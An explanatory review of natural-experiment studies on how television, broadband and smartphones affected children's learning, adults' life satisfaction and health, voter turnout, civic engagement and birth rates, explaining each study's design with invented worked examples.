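Researchers know more about what children gave up to watch television than about what couples gave up. A 1959 survey compared two similar towns in western Canada, only one of which had television. *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2007) reports that first graders in the town with television watched for about 100 minutes a day. Compared with first graders in the other town, they spent 35 fewer minutes on radio, 33 fewer at play, 20 fewer on reading and films, and 13 fewer asleep, which together about equals their viewing time. The differences were similar among sixth graders, who also did 15 minutes less homework.

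A child who gives up half an hour of radio for television probably learns no less, but one who gives up 20 minutes of reading could learn less. Television also taught some things, such as words and facts.

### Pupils who grew up as stations opened

In autumn 1965, researchers tested American pupils for the Coleman Study, a national survey mainly about racial differences in schooling. Gentzkow and Shapiro used the scores of about 347,000 pupils in grades 6, 9 and 12. Nearly all of them had television by 1965, but some had not had it before they started school.

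In a city whose first station opened in 1954, twelfth graders born in 1948 reached school age without television, while sixth graders born in 1954 grew up with it. In a city with a station since 1948, both groups grew up with it. If early television harmed learning, twelfth graders in the late city should do better, relative to its sixth graders, than twelfth graders in the early city do relative to theirs. This difference-in-differences design compares age groups within the same schools.

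Gentzkow and Shapiro measured a child's exposure as the expected number of years between ages 2 and 6 in which the family owned a set. If 10% of a county's households owned one when a child was two, and 11%, 12%, 13% and 14% did in the next four years, the child's exposure was 0.6 years. The study used the date of the first station as an instrumental variable, so the estimates don't depend on which families chose to buy a set. Twelfth graders had less exposure than sixth graders, and the gap was about 1.1 years larger in the last cities to get television than in the earliest.

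An extra year of preschool television raised average test scores by 0.02 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The data rule out a loss of more than about 0.03 standard deviations a year, which is less than half a point on an IQ scale. For comparison, the Perry Preschool programme for poor children raised scores at age 14 by about 0.25 standard deviations for each year a child attended. Reading scores rose by 0.06 standard deviations and general knowledge scores by 0.07 for each year of television, while maths scores fell by 0.02, though all three changes could be due to chance.

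The gains were larger for children whose homes offered less English or less schooling.

| Effect of one more year of preschool television (standard deviations) | Average score | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Family spoke another language at home | +0.08 | +0.09 |
| Family spoke English at home | +0.02 | +0.05 |
| Mother had not finished high school | +0.04 | +0.09 |
| Mother had finished high school | +0.01 | +0.05 |
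| Non-white pupils | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| White pupils | +0.00 | +0.03 |

The margins of error are wide, and only the reading gains for the first and third groups are clearly different from zero. To combine these comparisons, Gentzkow and Shapiro used family background to predict how often parents had read to each child before the child started school. At the tenth percentile of this index, a year of television raised average scores by 0.087 standard deviations. At the ninetieth, it lowered them by 0.026, though that loss could be due to chance. The decline in television's effect as predicted reading increases is statistically significant.

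Correlations in the same data would not have shown whether television helped or harmed learning, because their direction depended on which factors Gentzkow and Shapiro adjusted for. When they adjusted for race and parents' education but not wealth, pupils who watched more television scored higher, but when they adjusted for wealth and not the other two, those pupils scored lower.

Their estimates cover only television watched before starting school, because pupils in every city were watching by about age six. The amount of viewing was also modest. A small 1958 survey in San Francisco found that three-year-olds watched 0.7 hours on a weekday and five-year-olds watched 2.3 hours.

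### Norwegian boys read less

Evidence from Norway is less reassuring. *Television, Cognitive Ability, and High School Completion* (Hernæs, Markussen and Røed, 2016) followed about 600,000 people born between 1974 and 1987. To measure each person's exposure to commercial cable, the researchers added up the yearly share of households with cable in the person's municipality over their first 18 years, so four years at half coverage count as two years of full coverage. Because families could move to get cable, the researchers isolated the part of exposure that came from the municipality of birth.

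Companies wired densely populated places first, because each cable served more homes there. Population density was the only 1980 characteristic that clearly predicted how much cable a municipality later got. Hernæs and colleagues therefore allowed trends to differ by population density, and also by income, schooling and men's earlier test scores.

Norwegian men took a test of arithmetic, word similarities and figures before military service. Each year of full cable coverage lowered their scores by 0.53% of a standard deviation, or 0.08 IQ points. It also cut 0.33 percentage points from the share who had finished high school by age 21, which averaged 67%. The army didn't test girls, and their completion rates did not change.

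Multiplied by 18, the losses come to roughly 1.5 IQ points and 6 percentage points for a boy with full coverage throughout childhood. Hernæs and colleagues compare the IQ loss to missing half a year of school. Few boys had nearly that much exposure, and the average was a little over three years. Conscripts' average IQ fell by 1.9 points over the period, and cable accounts for only about 0.24 points of that.

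The evidence on school completion is firmer than the evidence on IQ, which falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Hernæs and colleagues also compared brothers whose exposure to television differed because of their ages. The estimate for IQ was the same, but its margin of error was almost five times as wide, so the comparison adds little evidence.

Surveys of 9- to 18-year-olds suggest that boys lost more because television displaced their reading. Boys with cable at home watched 11.5 more minutes of television a day than boys without it and read 5.4 fewer minutes, out of an average of 35. Girls with cable watched almost 19 more minutes and read no less. If television itself had done the damage, girls should have lost at least as much as boys. This part of the argument is weaker because families chose whether to subscribe, and those that did may already have cared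 less about their sons' reading.

The published version, Hernæs, Markussen and Røed (2019), reports that the losses look largest for boys from more educated families. We would expect this if those boys had been reading more or benefiting more from reading. Similarly, in the United States, children whose parents were likely to read to them had the least to gain from television.

### British eleven-year-olds went out less

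In Britain, more television seems to have raised test scores. Nieto Castro had found that the switch to digital television led more mothers to take jobs. In a 2019 working paper, *Television, Time Use and Academic Achievement*, he linked the switch dates to average scores at about 16,000 schools on the national tests that English pupils take at the end of primary school, at age 10 or 11. Scores rose by 0.028 standard deviations after an area switched.

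This figure is in standard deviations of school averages, which vary less than individual pupils' scores, so it isn't comparable with the American or Norwegian numbers. School averages had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so the gain was roughly 0.05 points on a test where the average was about 28. The gain was larger, between 0.07 and 0.09 standard deviations, in schools that had scored below the median before the switchover began. Schools above the median showed no clear change.

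The published version, Nieto Castro (2025), *Television and Academic Achievement*, uses individual pupils' records and finds that economically disadvantaged children account for the improvement. Lund University's *Can technological innovations in entertainment boost academic performance?* describes the data as more than seven million yearly records from 2006 to 2019 and reports the clearest gains four years after an area switched.

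Nieto Castro used a survey of 10- to 15-year-olds to find out what children had given up. After the switchover they were less likely to drink alcohol, and poorer children accounted for most of the change. They spent the same amount of time on homework. According to Lund University, nearly one in five children in the survey had drunk alcohol in the past month.

Drinking itself can hardly explain the test scores of many ten-year-olds. It is more plausibly a sign of how a child spends the evening, since a ten-year-old who drinks is probably out with older children and no adult. If so, more television would have helped by keeping some children at home. The switchover may also have helped children because mothers who took part-time jobs brought in extra money. The test results can't separate the two explanations.

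### The same hour for two children

DellaVigna and La Ferrara's formula compares a medium with the activities it replaces. Suppose two four-year-olds, Ana and Ben, would each learn four new words from an hour of ordinary television. Without television, Ana would spend the hour playing alone and learn two words. Ben would spend half the hour listening to his father read, which teaches eight words an hour, and half playing alone, so he would learn ½ × 8 + ½ × 2 = 5 words.

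| Invented figures | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Words learned in the hour without television | 2 | 5 |
| Change with an ordinary programme (4 words) | +2 | −1 |
| Change with an educational programme (7 words) | +5 | +2 |
| Change with a cartoon that has little speech (1 word) | −1 | −4 |

Ana and Ben learn the same four words from the ordinary programme, but it helps Ana and harms Ben. Ben's loss also depends on which part of the hour television replaces. If his father turns on the television only for the half-hour when Ben would have played alone, Ben learns two words instead of one.

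Gentzkow and Shapiro's estimates of +0.087 and −0.026 standard deviations fit this reasoning. If a year of television taught both groups of children equally, the gap of about 0.11 measures how much more the second group's alternatives to television would have taught them than the first group's would have. It does not measure how much either group learned from television.

But Ana might also learn more than Ben from the same programme, for example if her family speaks Spanish and television is her main source of English. This content effect could produce the same pattern, but the advantage should then be concentrated in language and general knowledge. In the Coleman data, the gap between children whose parents were likely to read to them and other children was about as large in maths and spatial reasoning as in vocabulary and reading. Television in the 1950s taught little maths, so displacement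 is the better explanation for most of the gap.

### What was on

The last two rows of the table show that a different programme can change the result for both children. *Sesame Street*, an American show that began in 1969, was an attempt to do this. Its makers wanted to prepare children for first grade and narrow the gap between poor and better-off children.

Kearney and Levine (2016), in *Early Childhood Education by MOOC*, used differences in television reception to test whether *Sesame Street* worked. (They think of the show as a MOOC, a free online course open to anyone.) About half of the public stations that carried it broadcast on UHF, a band that many sets of the time couldn't pick up. According to DellaVigna and La Ferrara's account of the study, about a third of Americans had no access to the show at first. Kearney and Levine compared children who were under seven in 1969 with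 older children, who had already started school, in counties with good and poor reception.

The outcome was whether children were in the right grade for their age or had fallen behind by starting late or repeating a year. Children who lived where reception was better were more likely to be in the right grade. The effect was strongest for boys, Black children and children in poor areas. Wellesley College's *Study Co-Authored by Wellesley Professor Shows Watching Sesame Street Improves School Readiness* reports that the effect lasted throughout elementary school. This measure misses children who learned more but would have been in the right grade anyway, so it probably understates how many benefited.

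The later effects on these children are less clear. The working paper found no significant effect on dropping out of high school or going to college, and very small gains in employment and wages. The published version, Kearney and Levine's *Early Childhood Education by Television*, calls the long-run estimates generally imprecise. There could therefore be a lasting benefit that the census data are too coarse to detect.

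*Sesame Street* probably replaced other programmes more than it replaced reading or play, since most American homes already had a television. Kearney and Levine relied on the same idea when they advised parents in The New Republic. They wrote that the average American preschooler was watching four hours a day, so parents who already allow television should put on something educational. Some readers went further and compared the show with preschool. The Heckman Equation's *Lessons from Sesame Street* objected that the study measured the effect of access to the show and did not compare it with a good preschool.

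Italy's digital switchover changed content in the other direction. It happened in the same years as Britain's, but British viewers kept watching the same mix of programmes, while Italian children got about a dozen channels of their own. Caria, Checchi and colleagues (2026) found in *More Channels, Lower Scores* that the cartoons and other children's entertainment broadcast on all channels together rose from 12 hours on an average day in 2007 to 179 in 2013. Children aged 4 to 14 watched the two main new children's channels for about 5 minutes a day before the switch and almost 30 minutes two years after it. A new educational channel attracted almost no one.

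Two years after an area switched, pupils' scores were 0.08 standard deviations lower in literacy and 0.12 lower in maths than in areas still waiting. Scores in both groups of areas had followed similar trends before the switch. Italians who had Mediaset's channels as children also had lower skills as adults.

Caria and colleagues also estimate the effect on children whose families got a digital decoder because of the switch. Decoder ownership rose from about 40% of households to 80%, so they divide the average effects of the switch by 0.4 and get losses of 0.20 in literacy and 0.30 in maths. These losses are suspiciously large. The maths loss is larger than the gain poor children made from a year of the Perry programme, but the extra viewing on the two channels was about 25 minutes a day. Families that already had a decoder may also have gained channels at the switch, which would make the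 divided figures too large, so the undivided estimates are safer.

The Italian results support displacement only in part. Most Italian primary pupils attend school only in the morning, so their afternoons are free. Their literacy scores fell by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.03 for full-day pupils, as we would expect if television took time that children would have spent reading. But maths scores fell by about the same amount in both groups. Losses were also similar for children of more and less educated parents, unlike in the United States, Norway and Britain. Perhaps Italian children of every background gave up similar things, such as homework, or perhaps the cartoons affected their attention in school. Caria and colleagues can't tell, because they have no data on how the children spent their afternoons.

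Immigrant pupils in Italy lost less in literacy than other pupils did (0.065 against 0.14), but about as much in maths. The difference in literacy could be due to chance. If it is real, it suggests that even cartoons can teach children some of a language their family doesn't speak at home.

### Does age decide it?

Caria and colleagues suggest that the British and Italian results differ partly because of age. They treat the British pupils, who were 10 or 11, as close to middle-school age. In Italy, literacy fell by 0.13 standard deviations in primary school and 0.04 in middle school, and maths fell by 0.15 and 0.09. Young children are worse at controlling their own attention, and older ones already had computers and phones to distract them.

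Age is a weak explanation for this contrast. Italian fifth graders are also 10 or 11, and they are in the primary group that lost most. The gap between primary and middle schools could be due to chance. The difference in programmes and the free afternoons better explain why the two countries' results differ.

Norwegian boys also did worse when cable arrived while they were young. Each year of coverage before age 13 lowered ability scores by about 0.8% of a standard deviation, compared with 0.3% for each year in the teens. The loss in high school completion was largest for coverage between ages 6 and 12, at 0.63 percentage points a year, and close to zero after that. Boys form the habit of reading for pleasure, if they do, at roughly those ages. In Notel, too, it was the younger children who lost their lead in reading fluency once television arrived.

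Gentzkow and Shapiro detected no harm, on average, to American preschoolers of the 1950s, which suggests that early childhood isn't always the most dangerous time to watch television. Most of these children were too young to read for themselves, so television couldn't replace much reading except what their parents did aloud. A seven-year-old who has just learned to read has more to lose from an hour of television, because practice makes reading easy enough to enjoy.

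## Did television make people less happy or less healthy?

Adults in rich countries have long chosen to watch several hours of television a day. Most economists would infer that they enjoy it more than anything else they could do with the time. Economists who study happiness have doubted this, and for years they used television as one of their main examples of people choosing badly.

### Watching more than you meant to

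Frey, Benesch and Stutzer (2006), in *Does watching TV make us happy?*, argued that many people watch more television than is good for them by their own standards. The pleasure is immediate, and a viewer doesn't have to dress, buy a ticket or find a partner with a free evening. The harms come later, such as tiredness the next morning or a friendship that has lapsed by the next year. They cite a finding that 40% of American adults and 70% of teenagers admitted to watching too much. They also mention people who put an uncomfortable chair in front of the set to limit their viewing, which someone with perfect self-control wouldn't need to do.

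Benesch, Frey and Stutzer (2010) model this argument in *TV Channels, Self-Control and Happiness*. Let *u*(*x*) be the enjoyment from *x* hours of television, *c*(*x*) the later cost, and δ the ordinary discount people apply to the future. A viewer plans to stop when the enjoyment from a little more television equals its discounted cost, *u*′(*x*) = δ*c*′(*x*). While watching, she counts only a fraction β of that cost, so she watches longer than she planned, until *u*′(*x*) = βδ*c*′(*x*).

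In this model, better television can make a viewer worse off. In the invented example below, the viewer counts half of the harm to her the next day when she decides whether to watch another hour.

| Invented figures | Enjoyment, few channels | Enjoyment, many channels | Cost the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Second hour | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Third hour | 2 | 4 | 7 |

With few channels, she stops after two hours because the third has a benefit of 2 and a downside that feels like 3.5. Her evening is worth 9 − 4 = 5. With many channels, the third hour has a benefit of 4, so she watches it, and her evening is worth 15 − 11 = 4. If she had stopped after two hours, as she planned, the extra channels would have raised the value of her evening to 7.

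Frey and colleagues studied television viewing and happiness among 42,021 people in 22 European countries. After adjusting for income, age, work, marriage and other characteristics, people who watched more than two and a half hours on a weekday rated their lives 0.18 points lower on a 0-to-10 scale than people who watched less than half an hour. This difference is about a third of the gap between married people and people who had never married and had no partner.

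Bruni and Stanca (2008), in *Watching Alone*, emphasized a different harm, less time spent with other people. Using answers from 259,947 adults in 80 countries, they found that people who spend more time with others tend to be more satisfied with their lives, and that television crowds out that time. They suggested that this helps explain why people don't become much happier as their incomes rise. In a companion paper, they argued that television also makes people want more money. *A Note on Income Aspirations, Television and Happiness* accepted that theory but criticized the evidence for it.

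### Unhappy people may watch more

Frey and colleagues acknowledged that their result was a correlation and that unhappy people might turn to television. To investigate further, they separated people with valuable uses for their time from people with time to spare. Among managers, professionals and the self-employed, those who watched more than an hour and a half a day were 0.23 to 0.39 points less satisfied than those who watched very little. Retired and unemployed people showed no such gap. Frey and colleagues found it hard to see why unhappiness would lead only busy people to watch more television.

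One possible reason is that heavy viewing is a better sign of unhappiness among busy people. About half of the retired and unemployed watched more than two and a half hours a day, so an unhappy pensioner's viewing would not stand out. Only 19% of the busy group watched that much, and many of them may have been ill, lonely or exhausted.

Benesch and colleagues tested the prediction about extra channels on about 128,000 people in 76 national samples. They focused on the tenth of people who watched far more than others of similar age, income and education. These heavy viewers were 0.12 points less satisfied in a country with ten channels than in one with three, a difference that barely meets the loosest standard commonly used for statistical significance. Benesch and colleagues could not rule out that a wider choice of channels draws more unhappy people into heavy viewing.

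Some evidence of poor self-control comes from a study of Israeli neighbourhoods that got cable. The share of viewers who said they often watched more than they intended rose from 28% to 41% within a year. This supports the claim that people watch more than they plan to, but it doesn't show that cable made them less happy.

### A spare frequency in West Germany

In 2006, Frey and colleagues knew of no natural experiment that could settle the question. In *Television, health, and happiness* (2026), Chadi and Hoffmann found one in Europe.

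West Germany effectively banned commercial television until a court decision in 1981, and the first commercial channels opened in 1984. Few households could watch them because the state was slow to provide cable, so the channels wanted to reach ordinary aerials. But the law allowed new transmitters only for public broadcasting. Commercial channels could use only frequencies that happened to be free on existing masts, and hardly any of the powerful ones were. The strongest free frequency was at Wesel, in the west of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, on a mast dating from the 1960s. In 1988 it went to RTLplus, an entertainment channel whose biggest hit was the American series *Knight Rider*. Politicians influenced which company got the frequency, but not where a spare one existed.

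Chadi and Hoffmann used a large national survey that was already interviewing the same West Germans every year. They compared changes between 1987 and 1989 in counties that the new signals reached with changes elsewhere. Before the channel arrived, people within range of Wesel closely resembled other West Germans in age, income, schooling and marital status.

Viewing rose by about 0.85 hours a week across all areas that any commercial signal might have reached, and by 1.59 hours around Wesel, where the signal was strong enough to pick up with a simple indoor aerial. Housework fell by a similar amount. Time spent on paid work, childcare, training, repairs and hobbies did not clearly change.

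| Outcome | Change in the Wesel area | Change per extra weekly hour of television |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (0–10) | +0.29 | +0.18 |
| Satisfaction with health (0–10) | +0.10 (could be chance) | +0.06 (could be chance) |
| Saw a doctor in the past three months | −1.1 points (could be chance) | −0.7 points (could be chance) |

The last column uses the signal as an instrumental variable, dividing the change in each outcome by the change in viewing. For life satisfaction, this gives 0.291 ÷ 1.586 = 0.184.

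### How the correlation changed sign

Chadi and Hoffmann found the usual negative correlation between television viewing and life satisfaction in the same German survey, and again in a telephone survey they ran in 2015. When they followed the same people from year to year instead of comparing different people, the link almost disappeared. When they used only the extra viewing that the new signal caused, the link became positive.

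An invented example shows how heavy viewers can be less happy than light viewers even when television makes people happier. Half the people in a region are contented, watch 10 hours a week and rate their lives at 8. The other half are unhappy, watch 30 hours and rate theirs at 5. The heavy viewers watch 20 more hours and score 3 points lower, a difference of −0.15 points an hour, even if television has nothing to do with their unhappiness. Now a new channel leads everyone to watch 1.6 hours more and raises every score by 0.3. Heavy viewers still score 3 points below light viewers, so the correlation is still −0.15 an hour. Comparing the region with one that did not get the channel gives 0.3 ÷ 1.6, or about +0.19 an hour. This second comparison is the one that measures television's effect, because the transmitter's reach had nothing to do with who was unhappy.

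The positive effect is surprisingly large. In earlier research on the same survey, losing a job lowered life satisfaction by 0.5 to 1 point, so an extra hour and a half of television a week would offset a third or more of that loss. The estimated effect per hour is probably too high, for two reasons. First, many Germans looked down on television, and the survey recorded viewing only in whole hours, so people may have underreported the increase in their viewing. Second, people were already watching about 20 hours a week. If someone swapped a dull public programme for *Knight Rider*, she enjoyed her evening more without watching more television, but the estimate would include that improvement in the effect of the extra hours.

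Chadi and Hoffmann tested whether choice alone made people happier by looking at northern counties that received two commercial channels. The second channel added nothing to life satisfaction. The test is weak because few respondents lived there and a second entertainment channel may matter much less than the first. The 0.29 change for getting the channel is therefore more trustworthy than the 0.18 change for each hour.

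Even the 0.29 estimate depends on one transmitter, so a local improvement around Wesel in 1988 could have produced it. The estimate held up when Chadi and Hoffmann adjusted for local population and labour-market conditions, and life satisfaction around Wesel had not been rising faster than elsewhere in 1985–88. The gain lasted until 1992, with a dip in 1991, so a brief novelty effect is unlikely. Satisfaction with health rose slightly over those years.

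### What the German result leaves open

Heavy viewers in Germany gained too, even the quarter who had watched the most before the new channel arrived. This contradicts the finding that extra channels make heavy viewers less satisfied, but it doesn't refute the self-control argument as a whole. In the model, a viewer can benefit from a new channel and still watch more of it than she should. Benesch and colleagues made the same point about their own test.

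In a 2025 survey, Chadi and Hoffmann asked people who had been exposed to commercial television decades earlier whether they would change how they had used their time. Most would not, but a considerable number had regrets, almost all about television.

The health results are reassuring about a modest increase in viewing. They cover adults for about four years and rely mainly on people's ratings of their own health and their visits to doctors, so they would probably miss a disease that takes decades to develop. Chadi and Hoffmann say their results don't apply to a lifetime of excessive viewing or to addiction. A sixth hour of television in a day may also have a different effect from a third.

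The survey's list of activities also had no category for seeing friends, so the study can't test Bruni and Stanca's claim that television displaces time with other people. It does suggest that any such loss did not outweigh the pleasure of the new channel.

### British children had more difficulties

Evidence on children points the other way. In *The effect of TV viewing on children's obesity risk and mental well-being*, Nieto and Suhrcke (2021) estimate that children watched 620 more hours of television in the six years after Britain's switch to digital broadcasting, an increase of about 13%, or two hours a week.

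They measured the wellbeing of 10- to 15-year-olds with a questionnaire about emotional problems, behaviour, attention and relationships with other children. Scores run from 0 to 40, and higher scores mean more difficulties. The average was 10.6. Scores did not change in the years before an area switched. They rose soon afterwards and kept rising, and were 4.46 points higher after six years. Dividing this by the extra viewing gives an increase of 0.37 points, or 3.5% of the average, for one more hour of viewing a week over a year.

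The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. An increase of 4.46 points is more than three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is very large for two extra hours a week. Every area had switched by 2012, so the later estimates compare areas that had all had digital television for some time. Those estimates depend heavily on how well the statistical model separates the switchover from other trends in children's mental health. A newer method that allows the effect to differ between areas gave similar results. But the survey observed each child less than twice on average, and the estimates became much less precise when Nieto and Suhrcke compared children only with themselves.

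The evidence on weight is weaker. Nieto and Suhrcke estimate that watching one more hour of television a week for a year raised body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height, by 0.21 points, but they call this result only suggestive. An Australian study they cite found that an extra hour a day was associated with an increase of 0.41 points. Nieto and Suhrcke's estimate would imply an increase of about 1.5 points for the same seven hours a week, if each hour had the same effect.

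The changes in children's activities plausibly explain their difficulties. After the switchover, they took part in fewer social activities and sports, and reported having fewer friends. The social activities included youth clubs and live sport, but also pubs and hanging around the town centre. Staying home in the evening can keep children out of trouble as well as away from friends, which helps explain why the same switchover also reduced drinking and, as Nieto Castro found, raised poorer pupils' test scores.

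The same reasoning could explain why adults and children fared differently. German adults gave up housework, which few people miss, while British children gave up sport and time with other people. But this is a guess, because the studies also differ in country, decade and measure of wellbeing.

### Eating attitudes in Fiji

A study in Fiji suggests that television can harm health through its content. Fijians traditionally admired large bodies and encouraged hearty appetites, and eating disorders were almost unknown. Television reached the province of Nadroga in 1995. Researchers surveyed 63 schoolgirls about their eating attitudes within a month of its arrival, and 65 girls at the same schools three years later. The share with worrying scores rose from 13% to 29%. None of the first group said they made themselves vomit to control their weight, but 11% of the second group did. In interviews,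 girls said they wanted to be as slim as the actresses they watched.

This design is much weaker than a rollout study. The researchers had no comparison group without television, so anything else that changed in Fiji between 1995 and 1998 could explain the difference. The country was moving from subsistence farming towards paid work, and films, videos and magazines had arrived before television. The two groups were different girls, and the 11% was only seven people. Binge eating did not increase. In interviews, girls linked their wish to be thin to television, but someone explaining a change in herself may pick the most visible cause.

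In *Social network media exposure and adolescent eating pathology in Fiji* (2011), Becker, Fay and colleagues returned to the question with a 2007 survey of 523 girls at 12 schools. Remote areas still had little television, so the researchers could compare girls with different amounts of exposure. After they adjusted for weight, school location and other influences, friends' and schoolmates' access to television at home predicted a girl's eating problems, but her own viewing did not. Each step up a four-point scale of their access was associated with 60% higher odds that she was in the quarter of girls with the most problems.

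This is still a correlation, and girls with eating problems may choose friends from more westernized families. If the link is causal, a girl without a television could pick up a new ideal of thinness from friends whose families had a television.

### Good for the viewer, bad for the neighbours

That would be an externality, and externalities can make television harmful even if every viewer correctly chooses what they enjoy most. Suppose Maria would get 2 more points of enjoyment from an evening of television than from her choir. If she stays home, the nine other singers each enjoy the evening 0.3 points less because the choir sounds thinner. They lose 2.7 points in total, which is 0.7 more than Maria gains. Maria has no self-control problem and won't regret her choice, and she would still stay home if she foresaw every effect on herself.

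Chadi and Hoffmann suggest in their conclusion that television may have made viewers happier while weakening community life, breaking up couples and lowering birth rates. But they compared whole counties, so if Maria's choir was within range of Wesel, the 0.29 already includes the other singers' losses. Any local side effects that made people noticeably less satisfied within four years were therefore smaller than the gains.

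Other externalities would not appear in that comparison because they affect the whole country or take longer than four years to develop, such as the effect on children who read less. Others never make anyone feel less satisfied. For example, readers of American evening papers could not know which local stories their papers had stopped printing after television arrived.

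## Did the internet and social media repeat television's effects?

Researchers studying broadband have often started from television. Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues (2022) reasoned that if television, a one-way medium, could crowd out face-to-face contact, fast internet might too, since it offers programmes on demand and lets people talk back. Television's record supports more specific predictions. Turnout should fall, especially in the elections that the displaced media had covered best, and clubs should lose members. Births should fall if people watch small families they want to imitate, and otherwise change little. Children should fare worse than adults, since British children had more difficulties after gaining television channels, while West German adults became more satisfied.

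Broadband, smartphones and Facebook all reached some places before others, so economists could test these predictions with the methods they had used on television.

### The length of a telephone wire

Most early home broadband in Germany used DSL, which sends data over the copper wires of the telephone network. The signal fades with distance and is too weak for broadband beyond about 4,200 metres from the telephone exchange. West Germany's telephone monopoly had largely fixed the layout of its network in the 1960s, when the length of a wire did not affect calls. As a result, two neighbouring villages could have had identical telephone service for forty years, yet only one could get broadband.

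*E-lections* (Falck, Gold and Heblich, 2014) used this accident to study 3,333 small West German municipalities, comparing neighbours on the same telephone exchange. In those more than 4,200 metres from the exchange, about 14 percentage points fewer households could get DSL, and turnout fell by about half a point less between the late 1990s and 2004–08. Dividing the gap in turnout by the gap in coverage (0.5 ÷ 0.14) implies that going from no coverage to full coverage lowers turnout by about 3.6 points. Coverage in these municipalities rose by 77 points on average, which implies a loss of just under 3 points, over a third of the total fall in turnout.

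A simple comparison of places with more and less broadband gave a turnout loss of only 0.4 points, probably because companies wired places where people were already more likely to vote. The threshold comparison looks sound, since turnout on both sides of the threshold had followed similar trends in the 1990s, before anyone had DSL.

Broadband reduced turnout in Germany by about as much as television reduced it in American off-year elections, and the displacement of older news sources can explain both losses. Broadband subscribers watched less television, while newspaper circulation did not clearly change. Germans get most of their news about national politics from television, so turnout should have fallen most in federal and state elections. It fell by 4.3 points in those and by 2.0 points in local ones, although the local estimate is too imprecise to show that the two differ. In the United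 States, television had drawn readers away from newspapers, and it reduced turnout most in local races.

People with DSL spent about 1.3 more hours on entertainment on Sundays, the day Germans vote, so some may simply have stayed home instead of voting.

A different accident limited DSL access in parts of East Germany. In the 1990s the telephone company laid a new type of fibre-optic line in areas with about 11% of the population, and the line turned out to be incompatible with DSL. Turnout in those areas did not clearly differ from turnout elsewhere. But the margin of error for the effect of full DSL coverage runs from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 9, so East Germans may have reacted just as West Germans did.

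### Italian voters who came back

The German data stop in 2008, before social media mattered much in German campaigns. Campante, Durante and Sobbrio (2018), in *Politics 2.0*, followed Italian municipalities until 2013, again using their position in the old telephone network. Until 2008, broadband substantially lowered turnout in parliamentary elections. The 2013 version of *Politics 2.0* attributes the drop to voters with extreme views, who began to abstain. Meanwhile, broadband increased other kinds of political activity, online and offline. New political leaders then used the internet to win the abstainers back, and the loss of turnout reversed. Beppe Grillo's Five Star Movement, which organized largely online, fits this description.

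American television produced no such recovery. The gap between counties that got television early and those that got it late stopped widening after 1952 but did not close. A few thousand angry people can easily meet on the internet, where a politician can find them, but television gave viewers no way to find one another, and a protest party of the 1950s could not have bought a network.

The gain in turnout may be more than a recovery of the earlier loss. *Internet and Voting in the Web 2.0 Era* studied the Italian province of Trento, which installed faster broadband in its rural municipalities in stages. Turnout in national elections rose as it arrived, while shifts between parties were probably temporary. Italy was in a severe economic crisis at the time, and many voters had turned against the established parties. Broadband may raise turnout less in countries where voters have less to protest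 about.

### Clubs in Britain and Germany

In Britain, too, the speed of a home connection drops quickly with distance from the exchange. Geraci and colleagues used these differences in speed, along with repeated interviews from 1997 to 2017, and found that fast internet caused a significant decline in civic and political engagement. *High-speed internet led to a decline in civic and political engagement* (2022), a news summary of the study, lists community work among the activities that declined. Television had similarly reduced participation in Javanese villages.

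The British design relies on plain distance from the exchange. Falck and colleagues had criticized an earlier German study, which concluded that broadband raised turnout, for doing the same. They argued that distance may reflect other things about a place, so they relied on the 4,200-metre cut-off. Geraci and colleagues partly avoid the problem by comparing households before and after broadband arrived, but the centre and edge of a town may still have been on different trends.

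Bauernschuster, Falck and Woessmann (2011), in *Surfing Alone?*, found no evidence that the internet reduced social ties or civic engagement in Germany. They followed individuals over time and also used the fact that some phone lines in East Germany were incompatible with broadband. Some measures, including children's social activities, improved with broadband.

The results may differ because the internet replaced different activities. German broadband subscribers seem to have swapped evenings of television for evenings online, and because they would have been at home anyway, the switch took no time from group activities such as choirs. The British data continue until 2017, by which time most people carried the internet on their phones, which can take time from outings in a way that a living-room television could not. No study has tested this explanation directly.

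### Broadband and working mothers

Broadband gave people programmes, as television did, but also new ways to meet, work and look things up. In *Offline effects of online connecting*, Guldi and Herbst studied American teenagers as broadband spread between 1999 and 2007. They suggested that broadband could change the number of births by widening the choice of partners and giving young people more information. These effects could work against each other, since more partners might lead to more pregnancies and better information to fewer.

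*Does broadband Internet affect fertility?* (Billari, Giuntella and Stella, 2019) found that broadband in Germany raised births among highly educated women aged 25 to 45. It also increased the share of women working part-time or from home, the time they spent with their children and their satisfaction with life. The 2017 version of the study found no clear effect on men or on women with little education. Highly educated women are more likely to have jobs that can be done from home, and Billari and colleagues conclude that broadband made it easier for them to combine a career with a child.

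Television's record would not have led anyone to expect this. In Brazil it lowered births, mostly among women with little schooling.

### Did the iPhone lower American births?

The number of births per woman of childbearing age in the United States has fallen by 22% since 2007, and economists have struggled to explain why. *Is the iPhone Birth Control?* (Myers and Hooper, 2026) examines whether the iPhone, launched in June 2007, contributed to the decline. Until February 2011, Apple sold the phone in the United States only through AT&T, so people in counties without the carrier's mobile broadband had little use for one. Myers and Hooper compared 914 counties where AT&T covered more than 90% of residents with 1,399 where it covered fewer than 10%.

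Births to teenagers fell by 26.0% in the covered counties and 13.8% in the others. Phones can't explain that whole gap, because 66% of people in the average covered county lived in urban areas, compared with 28% elsewhere. Myers and Hooper corrected for this by giving more weight to uncovered counties that resembled the covered ones, either in population or in birth trends before the iPhone. With these corrections, the estimated drop in teenage births shrinks to between 4.5% and 8.0%. For women in their early twenties the drop is between 3.2% and 6.6%, and for most older women it is smaller. On these estimates, the iPhone accounts for 33–52% of the fall in the overall birth rate between 2007 and 2011.

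The researchers' best check uses AT&T's rivals Verizon and Sprint, which had strong networks but no smartphones until late 2009. The two carriers' coverage made no difference to births among teenagers and women in their early twenties in 2008 and 2009, but births in the areas they covered fell after they started selling Android phones. In ProMarket's *America's Most Effective Birth Control Wasn't a Policy. It Was a Phone* (2026), the researchers call this the strongest evidence yet that the link between smartphones and falling births is more than a correlation.

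The timing is a problem, though, because births to teenagers in covered counties dropped sharply from 2008, and almost all children born that year were conceived before July, when Apple released the first iPhone that could use AT&T's fast network. The original model cost $499 plus a contract of about $60 a month, so few teenagers could have owned one. Even in May 2011, only about one in eight Americans aged 20 to 24 had an iPhone.

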